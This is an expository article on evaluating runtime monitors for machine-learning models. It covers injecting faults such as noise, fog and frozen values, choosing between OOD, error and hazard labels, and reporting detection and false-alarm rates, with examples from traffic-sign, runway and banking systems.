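# Testing machine-learning monitors with injected anomalies and adversarial inputs

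## What a monitor does and how injection tests it

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model while it is in use and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a problem. Engineers add one because the monitored model learned its task from examples, so there is no full specification to check its outputs against, and a wrong output often looks just like a right one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into production, where a deployed system serves real users or operates in the real world.

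Monitors make mistakes too, and testers use injection to find out how many. They introduce a known fault or anomaly, so they know what the monitor should flag, and check whether it does. Injections range from blurred photographs and failing sensors to adversarial inputs, which someone computes or writes to cause an error within stated limits on how much of the input may change.

### A traffic-sign classifier and its monitor

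A classifier in a car might sort each camera image of a road sign into one of 43 kinds, the number in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of road-sign photographs. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) pairs a classifier of this sort with a monitor. The system cancels the classifier's reading if the monitor raises an alarm and accepts it otherwise.

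Suppose the sign shows 30 and the classifier outputs 80. This is a model error, meaning a wrong output, whatever its cause. The cause may be a fault, meaning a defect or disturbance in the input, hardware, software or model, such as fog in front of the lens or a damaged sensor. There may also be no identifiable fault, because classifiers get some ordinary photographs wrong. Such photographs are in-distribution, meaning they are like the training data. A Belgian sign with no German equivalent would be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, and none of the classifier's 43 classes could be correct.

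Cars now on sale misread speed limits fairly often. Intelligent speed assist, compulsory on new cars in the UK and the EU since July 2024, uses camera and GPS data to show the driver the current limit. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) describes tests of three such cars on real roads by Thatcham Research, a UK safety body. The worst car showed the wrong limit at about one in four places where the limit changed, and the best at about one in ten. EU approval rules measure accuracy by distance driven, and on that measure the same two cars scored 91.3% and 98.4%.

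Cancelling a reading is one of the mildest responses to an alarm. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy in which an alarm from the sign monitor switches the vehicle to a degraded cruise-control mode. Other systems hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. An unnecessary alarm can cause harm because these responses can be dangerous. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that a handover is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway.

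### Where a monitor looks

A monitor can examine what goes into the model, what happens inside it, or what comes out.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built an input monitor for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They computed the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail in every training image. They then fitted a distribution to each property and marked its extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if any property of a new image falls in those extremes. The same check on a sign camera would catch a picture taken straight into a low sun. The monitor is easy to build because it runs before the model and needs no access to it, but it can't separate the unusual pictures the model handles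 well from those it doesn't.

Each neuron in a neural network produces a number called its activation. A box monitor records each neuron's lowest and highest activations in one layer across the training images. Those ranges form a box, and the monitor flags any new image whose activations fall outside it. Activations carry information about how this particular model processes the image, but somebody has to choose which layer to monitor, and the 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on that choice.

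The simplest output monitor rejects any reading whose confidence, the score a classifier gives its own answer, falls below a set value. It can miss errors because neural networks can be wrong with complete confidence. Another kind applies a rule, such as rejecting speed limits that are not legal in the UK. All three of Thatcham's cars displayed such limits, including 15 and 100 mph, and the organisation's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Awan that systems should filter them out. This filter would reject a reading of 15 mph but would not catch a reading of 30 mph on a road where the limit is 50 mph.

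Some monitors rely on other sensors. Dario and colleagues had one that compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path they had designed the system for, without using the image.

### From score to alarm

Most monitors reduce their evidence to one number for each input, the score, and raise an alarm when it passes a fixed value, the threshold. The sign monitor of Arshadizadeh and colleagues, for example, computes the Wasserstein distance between each colour channel of a new photograph and the training data. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of values into the other. A raw distance means little by itself, so the monitor draws many random resamples and calculates the share that lie at least as far from the training data as the photograph does. That share, a p-value, is the score. If the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less,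 the monitor flags the photograph as unreliable.

Low scores are suspicious in that scheme, but high scores are suspicious in the invented example below. The monitor in the example is meant to catch wrong readings. Some monitors are meant to catch unusual inputs instead, and testers must choose between these two jobs before doing anything else. Each reading in the example has one of four outcomes. If the reading is wrong, an alarm is a detection and no alarm is a miss. If the reading is correct, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct pass.

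Say the classifier reads ten signs and gets four wrong. The wrong readings score 0.92, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.31. The six correct ones score 0.68, 0.47, 0.36, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

| Alarm above | Detections | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags 25% of wrong readings (the detection rate), misses the other 75% (the miss rate), and flags no correct readings (a false-alarm rate of zero). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. One wrong reading scores 0.31 and three correct ones score higher, so flagging every wrong reading without flagging correct ones would require a better score, not a different threshold. The correct reading at 0.68 might be a snow-dusted sign that the classifier read easily, which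 would make it a look-alike, a harmless input that resembles one the monitor should flag.

The example makes the monitor look better partly because prevalence, the share of all inputs that call for an alarm, is high, with four readings in ten wrong. If only one reading in a hundred were wrong, the same false-alarm rate would make false alarms far outnumber detections.

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues includes a real example of a threshold at the far end of its range. They tested three monitors on a mixture of German signs, which the classifier knew, and Belgian signs, which the monitors should have flagged. ODIN, a monitor that works on adjusted confidence values, has no fixed threshold, so they used the lowest confidence it had given on the training data. With that threshold, ODIN flagged every Belgian sign, but also 99% of the German ones. Another monitor, which tries to reconstruct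 the input image, missed 49% of the Belgian signs and flagged 50% of the German ones, which is about as good as chance. The classifier was small and the results are five years old, so they shouldn't be used to judge current monitors. They do show that even a perfect detection rate, like ODIN's, means little without the false-alarm rate.

A threshold that looks strict on the training data can also behave differently on other data. Dario and colleagues' input monitor rejected about 19% of the images of 79 runways that were new to the model, although the runway detector had handled most of the rejected images correctly.

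### Why testers manufacture faults

Testers have traditionally injected faults to save time. Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, note that a dependable digital system may run for years between failures, so anyone studying how it reacts to a fault has to make faults happen sooner. The argument is slightly different for machine learning. Wrong speed limits are evidently not rare, but any particular cause of them is, such as a camera that is starting to fail or a sticker designed to fool the classifier, and a tester needs many examples of each.

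Missing labels are the larger obstacle. A car that displays a limit of 30 on a road where the limit is 50 does not record the error. Naveed and colleagues found that the true answers are often unavailable at runtime, so engineers rely on indirect signs such as drift in the input data. Thatcham could count errors only because it compared each display with the actual limit. Waiting can also be dangerous, because a false limit can make the car brake or accelerate harshly when the speed display feeds the cruise control.

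A tester who injects an anomaly knows what it is and when it was introduced. The tester also controls its severity, meaning its strength on a stated scale, and can run the same photograph with and without it. Ferreira and colleagues applied 19 kinds of alteration at intensities from 1 to 5, so snow, for example, ranged from a few flakes to a heavy fall. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three strengths to 2,212 runway images, producing 33,180 altered images without needing to photograph runways in fog. The drawback is that testers inject only the faults they have thought of, and others may occur in production.

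### The FARM scheme

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers developed a scheme for organising such tests. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe an injection test by four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures (FARM). Jean Arlat also helped adapt the scheme to traffic signs in the 2021 benchmark.

| Set | What it contains | In the traffic-sign test |
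|---|---|---|
| Faults | What the tester deliberately introduces | Snow, fog, noise, blacked-out images, signs of unknown kinds, adversarial inputs |
| Activations | The work the system does during the test | A stream of sign photographs, some of them left clean |
| Readouts | What the tester records | The true sign, the classifier's reading, whether the alarm came, whether cancelling the reading helped, time and memory used |
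| Measures | What the tester computes from the readouts | Detection, miss and false-alarm rates; the system's accuracy with and without the monitor |

Benso and Di Carlo describe a fault by its type, its location and when it is injected. In the sign test, a fault could be random noise over the whole image for two seconds as the car nears a junction. There are too many combinations to run them all, so the tester has to select cases to suit the purpose. Hand-picked cases suit a search for design flaws in the monitor, while estimating how well it will perform requires random sampling. Benso and Di Carlo also complain that researchers often pick a type of fault because their tools can inject it easily, and admit to having made most of the mistakes they list. The temptation is just as strong with images, because brightening a photograph takes one line of code while imitating a sign half hidden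 by a branch takes much more.

The activations matter because a fault has an effect only in combination with an input. Fog that leaves a large, near sign legible may hide a small, distant one. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both faults and activations from what the system should expect in operation, to keep bias low. The sign benchmark falls short of this because it presents single photographs in random order, whereas a car films the same sign over many successive frames. The benchmark therefore can't measure the benefit of a monitor that looks for readings that flicker from frame to frame.

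A test must also include clean photographs to count false alarms on ordinary traffic. On familiar German signs, the classifier in the 2021 benchmark scored 0.96 by itself, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. Adding a monitor that could cancel the classifier's readings lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on which of the three monitors was used.

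### Testing the monitor and testing the model

A tester can use the same foggy photographs to test the model, by counting how many signs it misreads, or the monitor, by checking whether it raises an alarm when it should. The two results are easy to confuse.

An injected fault does not always cause an error. In computer hardware, for example, the fault may be in memory that the program never reads. Arlat and colleagues call such an experiment non-significant for measuring how well a system handles errors, because no error occurred. Similarly, a classifier may still read 50 as 50 through light fog. If the monitor raises an alarm, it correctly detects the fog but also rejects a correct reading.

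Ferreira and colleagues handle this by judging every alarm on two tasks, the narrow one of spotting altered images and the overall one of preventing wrong outputs. The alarm in light fog counts as a detection on the narrow task but as a false alarm on the overall task. The verdicts reverse when the classifier misreads a clean photograph and the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers make an exception for unknown kinds of sign, where an alarm always counts as correct because the classifier has no correct answer to give.

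The two verdicts can differ widely. When Dario and colleagues added their mildest level of random noise to the runway images, the detector made an error on 31.9% of them. The input monitor rejected practically every image, so it detected the noise almost perfectly and caught all of the errors, but it also discarded the 68% of images that the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because, they argue, such corruption is relatively rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for a failing sensor but much weaker for fog, which lasts for days in some places.

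So injection automatically provides a label only for the fault. To learn whether an error followed, the tester has to run the model on every altered input and compare its answer with the truth. Errors also differ in severity. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades each possible misreading of a sign from 0 to 2 by how dangerous it is. Reading a 30 sign as 20 gets a 1, and reading it as 50 gets a 2. Some errors have no effect on what the system does. In an example from the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have otherwise.

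## Deciding which inputs the monitor should flag

A tester must decide which inputs the monitor should flag before counting its misses or false alarms. Testers use three definitions. With OOD labels, the monitor should flag any input unlike the training data, even if the model handles it correctly. With error labels, it should flag any input the model gets wrong. With hazard labels, it should flag only errors that endanger the whole system, such as one that makes a car drive past a stop sign. The choice of definition can change a monitor's results from excellent to poor, even when its alarms are the same.

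### Six photographs and three sets of labels

Suppose these six photographs reach a car's traffic-sign classifier.

| Photograph | Reading | OOD? | Model error? | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 50 sign | 50 | No | No | No |
| 50 sign under light snow | 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Clean 30 sign | 20 | No | Yes | No |
| Clean stop sign | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parking sign of an unknown kind | No overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |
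| Stop sign in thick fog | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on a judgement about the car and the roads it drives on. Here the engineers decided they can tolerate a car that drives at 20 in a 30 zone or doesn't overtake for a while.

Now add a monitor that recognises OOD inputs perfectly. It flags the snowy sign, the unknown sign and the foggy stop sign.

| Labels used | Detections | False alarms |
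|---|---|---|
| OOD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Model error | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Hazard | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The clean stop sign that the classifier reads as 30 is the most worrying case in the set, and this monitor passes it.

Labeling inputs by hazard instead of by detector error can change the verdict on a real monitor just as sharply. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car stops if its detector finds someone in its path or if the monitor raises an alarm. They ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor was good at spotting the detector's errors, catching about three quarters of the faulty frames and wrongly flagging only 6.5% of all frames. But it did badly when judged by accidents.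 Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of those collisions but cut the car's driving time by 80%, because any alarm stopped the car and ended the run, so an early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed.

The same researchers tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. It rejected about 80% of the unsafe landing zones, but rejecting a safe zone can leave the drone with nowhere better to go. When they compared the zones the drone finally chose, the monitor had closed only about a third of the safety gap between the drone's choices without the monitor and those it would have made with perfect vision.

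Hazard labels come closest to what the system's owner cares about, but they take the most work to produce. The tester needs either a simulator or a table that grades each possible error, and the labels apply to only one system. If the engineers replace the emergency stop with gentle braking, the tester has to work out the labels again.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Many researchers test monitors on whether they flag out-of-distribution inputs, because they expect a model to do well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far this holds in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that monitors should be judged on finding the inputs on which the model is wrong, which they call "out-of-model-scope".

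One study used three public collections of small images, two of animals and objects and one of house numbers. It paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets: three with classes the model had never seen, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial inputs. The researchers ran all 27 OOD datasets through two network architectures.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from to flag all the unfamiliar images and pass all the familiar ones. Even with new classes, the median share of model errors that this detector flagged was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in most of those experiments. It did worse on altered images and adversarial inputs.

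The monitor for unusual inputs missed errors because models misread some familiar inputs. It also raised alarms on correct answers, because models often cope with inputs unlike their training data. To see how the two effects combine, suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong, 30% of blurred images wrong, and every image of a new class wrong.

| Test set | Errors on familiar images | Errors on unfamiliar images | Share of errors flagged | Share of alarms that are errors |
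|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 familiar, 10,000 of new classes | 500 | 10,000 | 95% | 100% |
| 10,000 familiar, 10,000 blurred | 500 | 3,000 | 86% | 30% |
| 10,000 familiar, 100 of new classes | 500 | 100 | 17% | 100% |

The classifier reads most of the blurred images correctly, so a larger share of its errors comes from familiar images, which the detector doesn't flag. With only 100 images of new classes, the detector misses five in six errors, even though it still detects new classes perfectly. Production data often looks more like that last row, since new kinds of road sign don't appear every day. The 0.93 figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of test images and shouldn't be assumed to hold for a deployed system.

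Out-of-distribution (OOD) labels can also mislead a team that is choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on all 54 combinations of dataset and network. A box monitor caught the largest share of model errors, but it did not stand out in the same way when they scored the monitors on OOD labels.

The distinction between out-of-distribution inputs and inputs the network misclassifies also matters when engineers build the monitor. Training images count as in-distribution, yet one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers left such images out while fitting a simple box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss in precision.

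It is also unclear where OOD begins. In one example, moderately brightening the images cut the classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Whether those images count as OOD is up to the tester. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown*, a 2024 study of how to set monitor thresholds, uses error labels partly to avoid this ambiguity.

### The case for OOD labels

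OOD labels do have practical advantages. They don't depend on a particular model, so a tester can prepare a set of unfamiliar images before the classifier is finished and reuse it for every later version, whereas error labels go out of date whenever engineers retrain the model. For images of new classes, the two kinds of label agree, since none of the classifier's possible answers is correct.

Dario and colleagues also label some inputs without reference to the model because those inputs fall outside its operational design domain, the conditions that engineers usually specify for a system's use. For their runway detector, these include a range of approach angles and clear daylight. A model might work outside those conditions, but it wasn't designed to. The boundary is easy to overlook. Only about 64% of the training images in the public dataset they used fell inside the approach path they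 had specified, and they discarded the rest.

Their results also show that a monitor designed to detect unusual inputs can be useful, even when judged on errors. On the ordinary test images, a box monitor that uses the runway detector's internal values was the better choice. It caught about as many errors as their input monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correctly handled images. The order reversed under medium-strength random noise, which made the runway detector fail on 60% of the images. The box monitor caught only about one in sixteen of those failures, while the input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues suggest that a disturbance that disrupts the model also disrupts a monitor that relies on the model's internal values. However, the input monitor isn't reliably better on altered images, since each monitor missed about five errors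 in six under medium frosted blur.

Whether OOD monitors are useful is a separate question from whether OOD labels are useful. The evidence for the input monitor comes from scoring it against the runway detector's errors.

A more fundamental objection is that many OOD detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some measure whether the input's features in the classifier are far from those seen in training, and others measure whether the classifier's prediction among its known classes is uncertain.

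A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate those two animals. If an aeroplane shares some features with dogs, the classifier may call it a dog with high confidence, although nobody would confuse the two. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for the two overlapped. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

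*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and found that they respond more to changes in an image's appearance than to new classes, and that many have no practical benefit for detecting either new classes or model errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were relatively poor at detecting errors.

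These detectors may still be useful as monitors, despite the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues. Suppose a detector flags an ordinary speed-limit sign because the classifier gives 30 and 80 similar scores. The alarm is false if inputs are labelled by whether they are out-of-distribution (OOD), but it may be correct if they are labelled by whether the classifier is wrong, since errors are more likely when the scores are close.

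For most tests, error labels are the better default, with every input of an unknown class counted as an error. Testers should still record each input's type so that they can calculate results for unfamiliar data separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) evaluate classifiers by a similar rule, that a system should accept only familiar inputs that the model has classified correctly. Their system uses one score for unfamiliarity and another for confidence, each with its own threshold. Adding the unfamiliarity score helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

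### Labelling the altered inputs

This procedure produces error labels for altered inputs:

1. Run the exact version of the model that will be deployed on both the original input and the altered one, and keep both answers.
2. Record whether each answer is wrong. If the model was already wrong on the original, the alteration did not cause the error.
3. Ask at least two people what the altered input shows. Don't tell them the model's answer or how the input was made, and let them answer "unsure".
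4. If they agree that the true label has survived, mark the input for an alarm if the model was wrong and for a pass if it was right.
5. If they disagree or are unsure, move the input to a separate set of ambiguous cases.

If people agree that the input now shows something else, the tester can correct the label or drop the input. If they agree that it shows nothing recognisable, such as a sign bleached completely white, no answer is correct and the monitor should flag it. After a model update, the tester needs to rerun the model and redo the resulting labels, but can reuse the people's judgements because they are about the image.

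An altered image of a 5 may no longer look like a 5, so people need to check whether each altered image still matches its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran this check on images from five tools that alter or generate images until a classifier misreads them. They recruited 220 people, had two of them judge each image, and discarded the images on which the two disagreed. Among the house-number images that people could still read as digits, only 38% on average had kept their original label.

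With one especially poor tool, people recognised 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Such tools search for images that change the classifier's answer, and turning a 5 into a real 1 is an effective way to change it. If the tester keeps the old label, the classifier's correct answer of 1 counts as an error, and a monitor that correctly raises no alarm is scored as having missed it.

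Newer tools do better, but their outputs still need checking. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asked people whether the original object was still present in generated photographs. They said yes for 79% of images from the paper's own tool, and for 46% and 29% of images from two earlier tools. They were unsure about 2.5% to 7.5% of images, and agreement among them was only fair. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 44% of generated handwritten digits, and 80% when the generator was kept closer to typical images.

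Simple corruptions such as mild blur are much less likely to change a label, but strong ones can hide the object completely. Checking tens of thousands of images of foggy runways by hand is impractical, so a reasonable compromise is to check a sample from each kind of corruption at each severity, and to drop any severity at which people can no longer identify the object.

Automatic checks are a poor substitute for human judgment. The two that Riccio and Tonella tried matched human judgments of whether an image was valid 78% of the time, and neither could determine whether the image's original label was still correct. Both checks reconstruct the image and reject it if the result is poor, as some monitors do. If a tester uses such a check to clean the test set, it will remove many of the images that a similar monitor would have flagged, or failed to flag, which makes the test partly circular.

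Ambiguous inputs need their own set because they have no single right answer. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines a truly ambiguous input as one that even a perfect expert could assign to more than one class, such as a handwritten digit halfway between 1 and 7. More training can't remove the ambiguity, and whether the model's prediction counts as an error depends on which label the input happened to be given.

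These ambiguous cases should be kept as a separate set, since a monitor may be right to flag them. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 monitors and found that those best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on invalid, OOD and adversarial images, and vice versa. A pooled score would therefore depend on how many ambiguous images the test contained. The right response can also differ. In their medical example, a scan with too little information to diagnose cancer calls for a stated probability and perhaps further tests, while a scan with an unfamiliar implant should go to a human expert.

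### Choosing the inputs that should pass

The other half of the test set consists of inputs that the monitor should not flag. Most should be ordinary inputs, sampled from what the system is likely to meet and not used to build the model or the monitor. A random split can leak information when images are very similar, so Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a given runway together when they divided their data for training. Successive frames of one road sign should also be kept together. Any ordinary input that the model gets wrong moves to the half that should be flagged.

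A test is too easy if its only harmless inputs are ordinary ones. In a fire-detection test, for example, a monitor that flags every greyish image would catch all the smoke and raise no false alarms on clear skies. Li, Sha and colleagues point out that a real fire detector also has to ignore fog, steam and odd lighting. Without these look-alikes in the test, the tester can't tell whether the monitor detects the danger itself or something that tends to accompany it.

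Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built harmless activity that looks like attacks into a simulated company network for testing attack detectors. For example, staff responding to a real incident can look like an insider using emergency access when there is no emergency, and nightly backups can look like someone copying unusually large amounts of data. Canale labelled the harmless activity as well as the attacks, so an engineer can see what caused each false alarm and what to fix.

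It is useful to pair each injected fault with a similar but harmless input. For example, signs with stickers designed to fool the classifier can be paired with signs that have ordinary graffiti, and images from a failing camera with images from a working camera at dusk. Altered inputs that the model still handles correctly are another readily available source of harmless inputs.

The tester should report false alarms on ordinary inputs and on look-alikes separately. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 40% of look-alikes. In a test with 900 ordinary inputs and 100 look-alikes, the combined false-alarm rate is 4.9%. With 500 of each, it is 20.5%, though the monitor hasn't changed. The rate on ordinary inputs gives a first idea of how often the monitor will interrupt normal work, while the rate on look-alikes shows which harmless situations it confuses with real faults.

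## Injecting anomalies into recorded data

The easiest way to inject an anomaly is to copy some recorded data, alter the copy and run the monitor on it. The live system stays untouched, and the tester can repeat exactly the same test on every new version of the monitor. The procedure has six steps:

1. List faults that could plausibly happen, starting from incident records.
2. Write each fault as a transformation, meaning a formula or short program that turns normal data into faulty data.
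3. Choose several severities for each transformation, from barely noticeable to extreme.
4. Choose where to inject: which images, hours or rows, and for how long.
5. Keep the altered data out of the monitor's training and out of the choice of threshold.
6. Check that each alteration had the intended effect and no other.

### Eight faults in a bank's figures

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, followed most of this procedure with data from the Swiss bank UBS. The bank's software calculates the daily value and risk of its credit derivatives, contracts tied to whether a borrower repays its debts. A monitor checks the results for signs of a stuck data feed or a misconfigured model. The software is a pricing engine rather than a learned model, but injection works the same way. The six months of data contained no confirmed errors, so the researchers wrote eight transformations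 to inject anomalies, based on incident records and their knowledge of such systems.

| Fault | What happens to the value *v* | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | *v* + 6 MAD for one day | Missing market data |
| Wrong scale | *v* multiplied or divided by 100 or 1,000 | Wrong unit or decimal place |
| Flipped sign | −*v* | Confused sign convention |
| Frozen value | The previous day's value, three days running | Stuck feed |
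| Sudden zero | 0 | Missing value |
| Drift | A change that grows to 6 MAD over ten days or more | Outdated input curve |
| Group shift | *v* ± 6 MAD for many trades on one day | Market-wide repricing |
| Three-day shift | *v* ± 6 MAD | Market shock lasting several days |

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of how far the values in a series typically are from their median. Each series has its own MAD, so a spike of 6 MAD is about equally conspicuous in a stable series and a volatile one.

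The cases in the last two rows arguably belong with the look-alikes, because a genuine market shock is not a calculation error. A monitor that raises no alert during one may be working correctly.

The researchers fitted their monitor on the first 89 trading days and injected faults only into the remaining 40. Across four sets of figures, it detected 62% to 84% of the injections and raised false alarms on 1.4% to 2.1% of normal values. These rates probably overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers also used the labelled injections to choose and weight the detection methods it combined. A better design would use one batch of injections for tuning and another for the final score.

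The results for each type of fault are more useful than the totals. All six statistical methods missed every frozen value, because the previous day's value is an ordinary one for the series. A simple rule that flags any value within about one part in a million of the previous day's caught them all with no false alarms. The rule did this well partly because the injection copies the output exactly. If a real market feed froze, the calculated value might still change slightly as the contract neared its end, and the rule would then miss it.

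Even the combined monitor caught only 58% of drift cases in the easiest set of figures and none in the most volatile. The researchers left scale errors and zeros out of the most volatile set because they look like normal behaviour there. This avoids unfair labels, but a real scale error would still be an error, so a tester who drops a fault for this reason should list it as something the monitor can't catch.

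### Transforming images

Noise is the simplest image fault to write down. In *ConwayNet* (2026), which uses three standard kinds, each pixel value *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the severity is a number *c*:

- Gaussian noise, which imitates electronic interference, adds to *x* a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*.
- Shot noise, which imitates a camera starved of light, replaces *x* with *k*/*c*, where *k* is a random count with mean *cx*. A smaller *c* means fewer counts and a grainier picture.
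- Impulse noise, which imitates faulty pixels, replaces a fraction *c* of the values with pure black or pure white.

Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. Each kind of noise has nine severities. For Gaussian noise, they range from 0.08 to 1.20, and at 1.20 the noise is wider than the range from black to white.

Other transformations are nearly as short. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a comparison of models that check whether a driver's eyes are open, imitates motion blur by smearing each picture horizontally over 5, 11 or 17 pixels. *RESBev* (2026), which concerns cars with six cameras, multiplies the brightness by 1.3, 1.8 or 2.2 for glare, mixes in grey light for fog, and overlays random flakes and reduces the contrast for snow. To simulate dead cameras, it blacks out some of the six views at random. It is also worth testing a camera that keeps sending its last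 good frame. This is the visual version of a frozen value, and every frame looks fine by itself.

Severity numbers from different tests are rarely comparable. The eye-state comparison uses Gaussian noise of 10, 25 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mildest setting is 0.04, half the mildest in *ConwayNet*, and its harshest is 0.16, which would fall between the second and third of *ConwayNet*'s nine steps. The steps within a test can also be uneven. The three darkness levels in *RESBev* multiply brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the second and third produce almost identical images. Testers should therefore report the physical setting along with the level number, and look at some of the images.

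Random transformations also need a fixed seed. The eye-state comparison uses five random versions of the noise at each level, the same five for every model, so no model is tested on easier noise than another.

When a record contains more than an image, the tester has to decide what else to change. Dario and colleagues altered their runway pictures but not the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. That is right for fog, which doesn't move the aircraft. It also means their monitor of position and attitude could not detect the alteration, so it should not be faulted for raising no alarm.

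### Transforming time series

*TimeRLM* (2026), a study of how well language models locate anomalies in long recordings, rescales each series to a standard deviation of 1 and then alters a window of 8 to 256 readings. A level shift adds a constant throughout the window. A spike adds values that rise to a peak in the middle and fall back to zero. A change in variance adds random noise, and a change in trend adds a ramp whose final value is also added to all later readings. In most tasks, the anomaly's size is between 2 and 6 standard deviations. Changes in variance last at least 64 readings because a shorter one would be hard to tell from a couple of spikes, which would make the label doubtful.

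A detector can be less accurate on long faults than on short ones. *Detection of collective and point anomalies in the presence of trend* (2025) tests a detector on series with injected level shifts of different lengths. For weak shifts, its accuracy was 0.73 when they lasted 30 readings on average, about 0.85 at 100 and at 400, and 0.65 at 800. A version that knew the true underlying trend scored 0.87 at 800. The ordinary version had evidently absorbed the long shifts into its estimate of the trend, a problem that tests with only brief faults would not reveal.

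### Transforming tables

The simplest table faults take one line of code each: blanking out a field, multiplying a weight by 1,000 as if someone had entered grams for kilograms, or swapping two columns such as height and width. Some faults leave certain rows unchanged, such as a swap of height and width when the two are equal, so the tester should compare each row before and after injection and remove the anomaly label from any row that stayed the same.

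Faults that involve several linked tables take more thought to inject. In *Towards Anomaly Detection on Relational Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built six tests with such faults from public databases of purchases, citations, advertisements and other records. To imitate review manipulation on Amazon, for example, they chose users with more than a quarter of their reviews in a single category. They then replaced five to ten of each user's reviews with reviews of products from a different category, and drew new ratings typical of that category.

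They replaced records but never added or deleted any. If they had added ten fake reviews to each chosen user, those users would have had unusually many reviews, and a monitor could have found them by counting reviews. For the same reason, they usually matched the chosen users to the rest by level of activity. They aimed to alter 5% of users but labelled a user as anomalous only after checking that the case met the conditions for that injection. In the advertising data, this left 2.8% of users labelled as anomalous.

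Replacing values can still make an anomaly detectable for unintended reasons. In a set of business orders, the intended anomaly was a rare combination of product, plant and shipping point, but the replacements came from the rarest 20% of values, so each was also unusual individually. When Li, Zhao and colleagues switched off the part of their monitor that examines links between tables, its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation) fell from 0.85 to 0.81 on the orders and from 0.85 to 0.67 on fashion purchases. The rare individual values may partly explain why the drop was smaller on the orders. To test for odd combinations alone, a tester could pick values that are common separately but never occur together.

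### A worked severity curve

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from hourly temperatures, and a monitor checks the temperature readings. The monitor's training data contains nine readings: 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 degrees. Their median is 20 degrees, and their distances from the median are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2 degrees.

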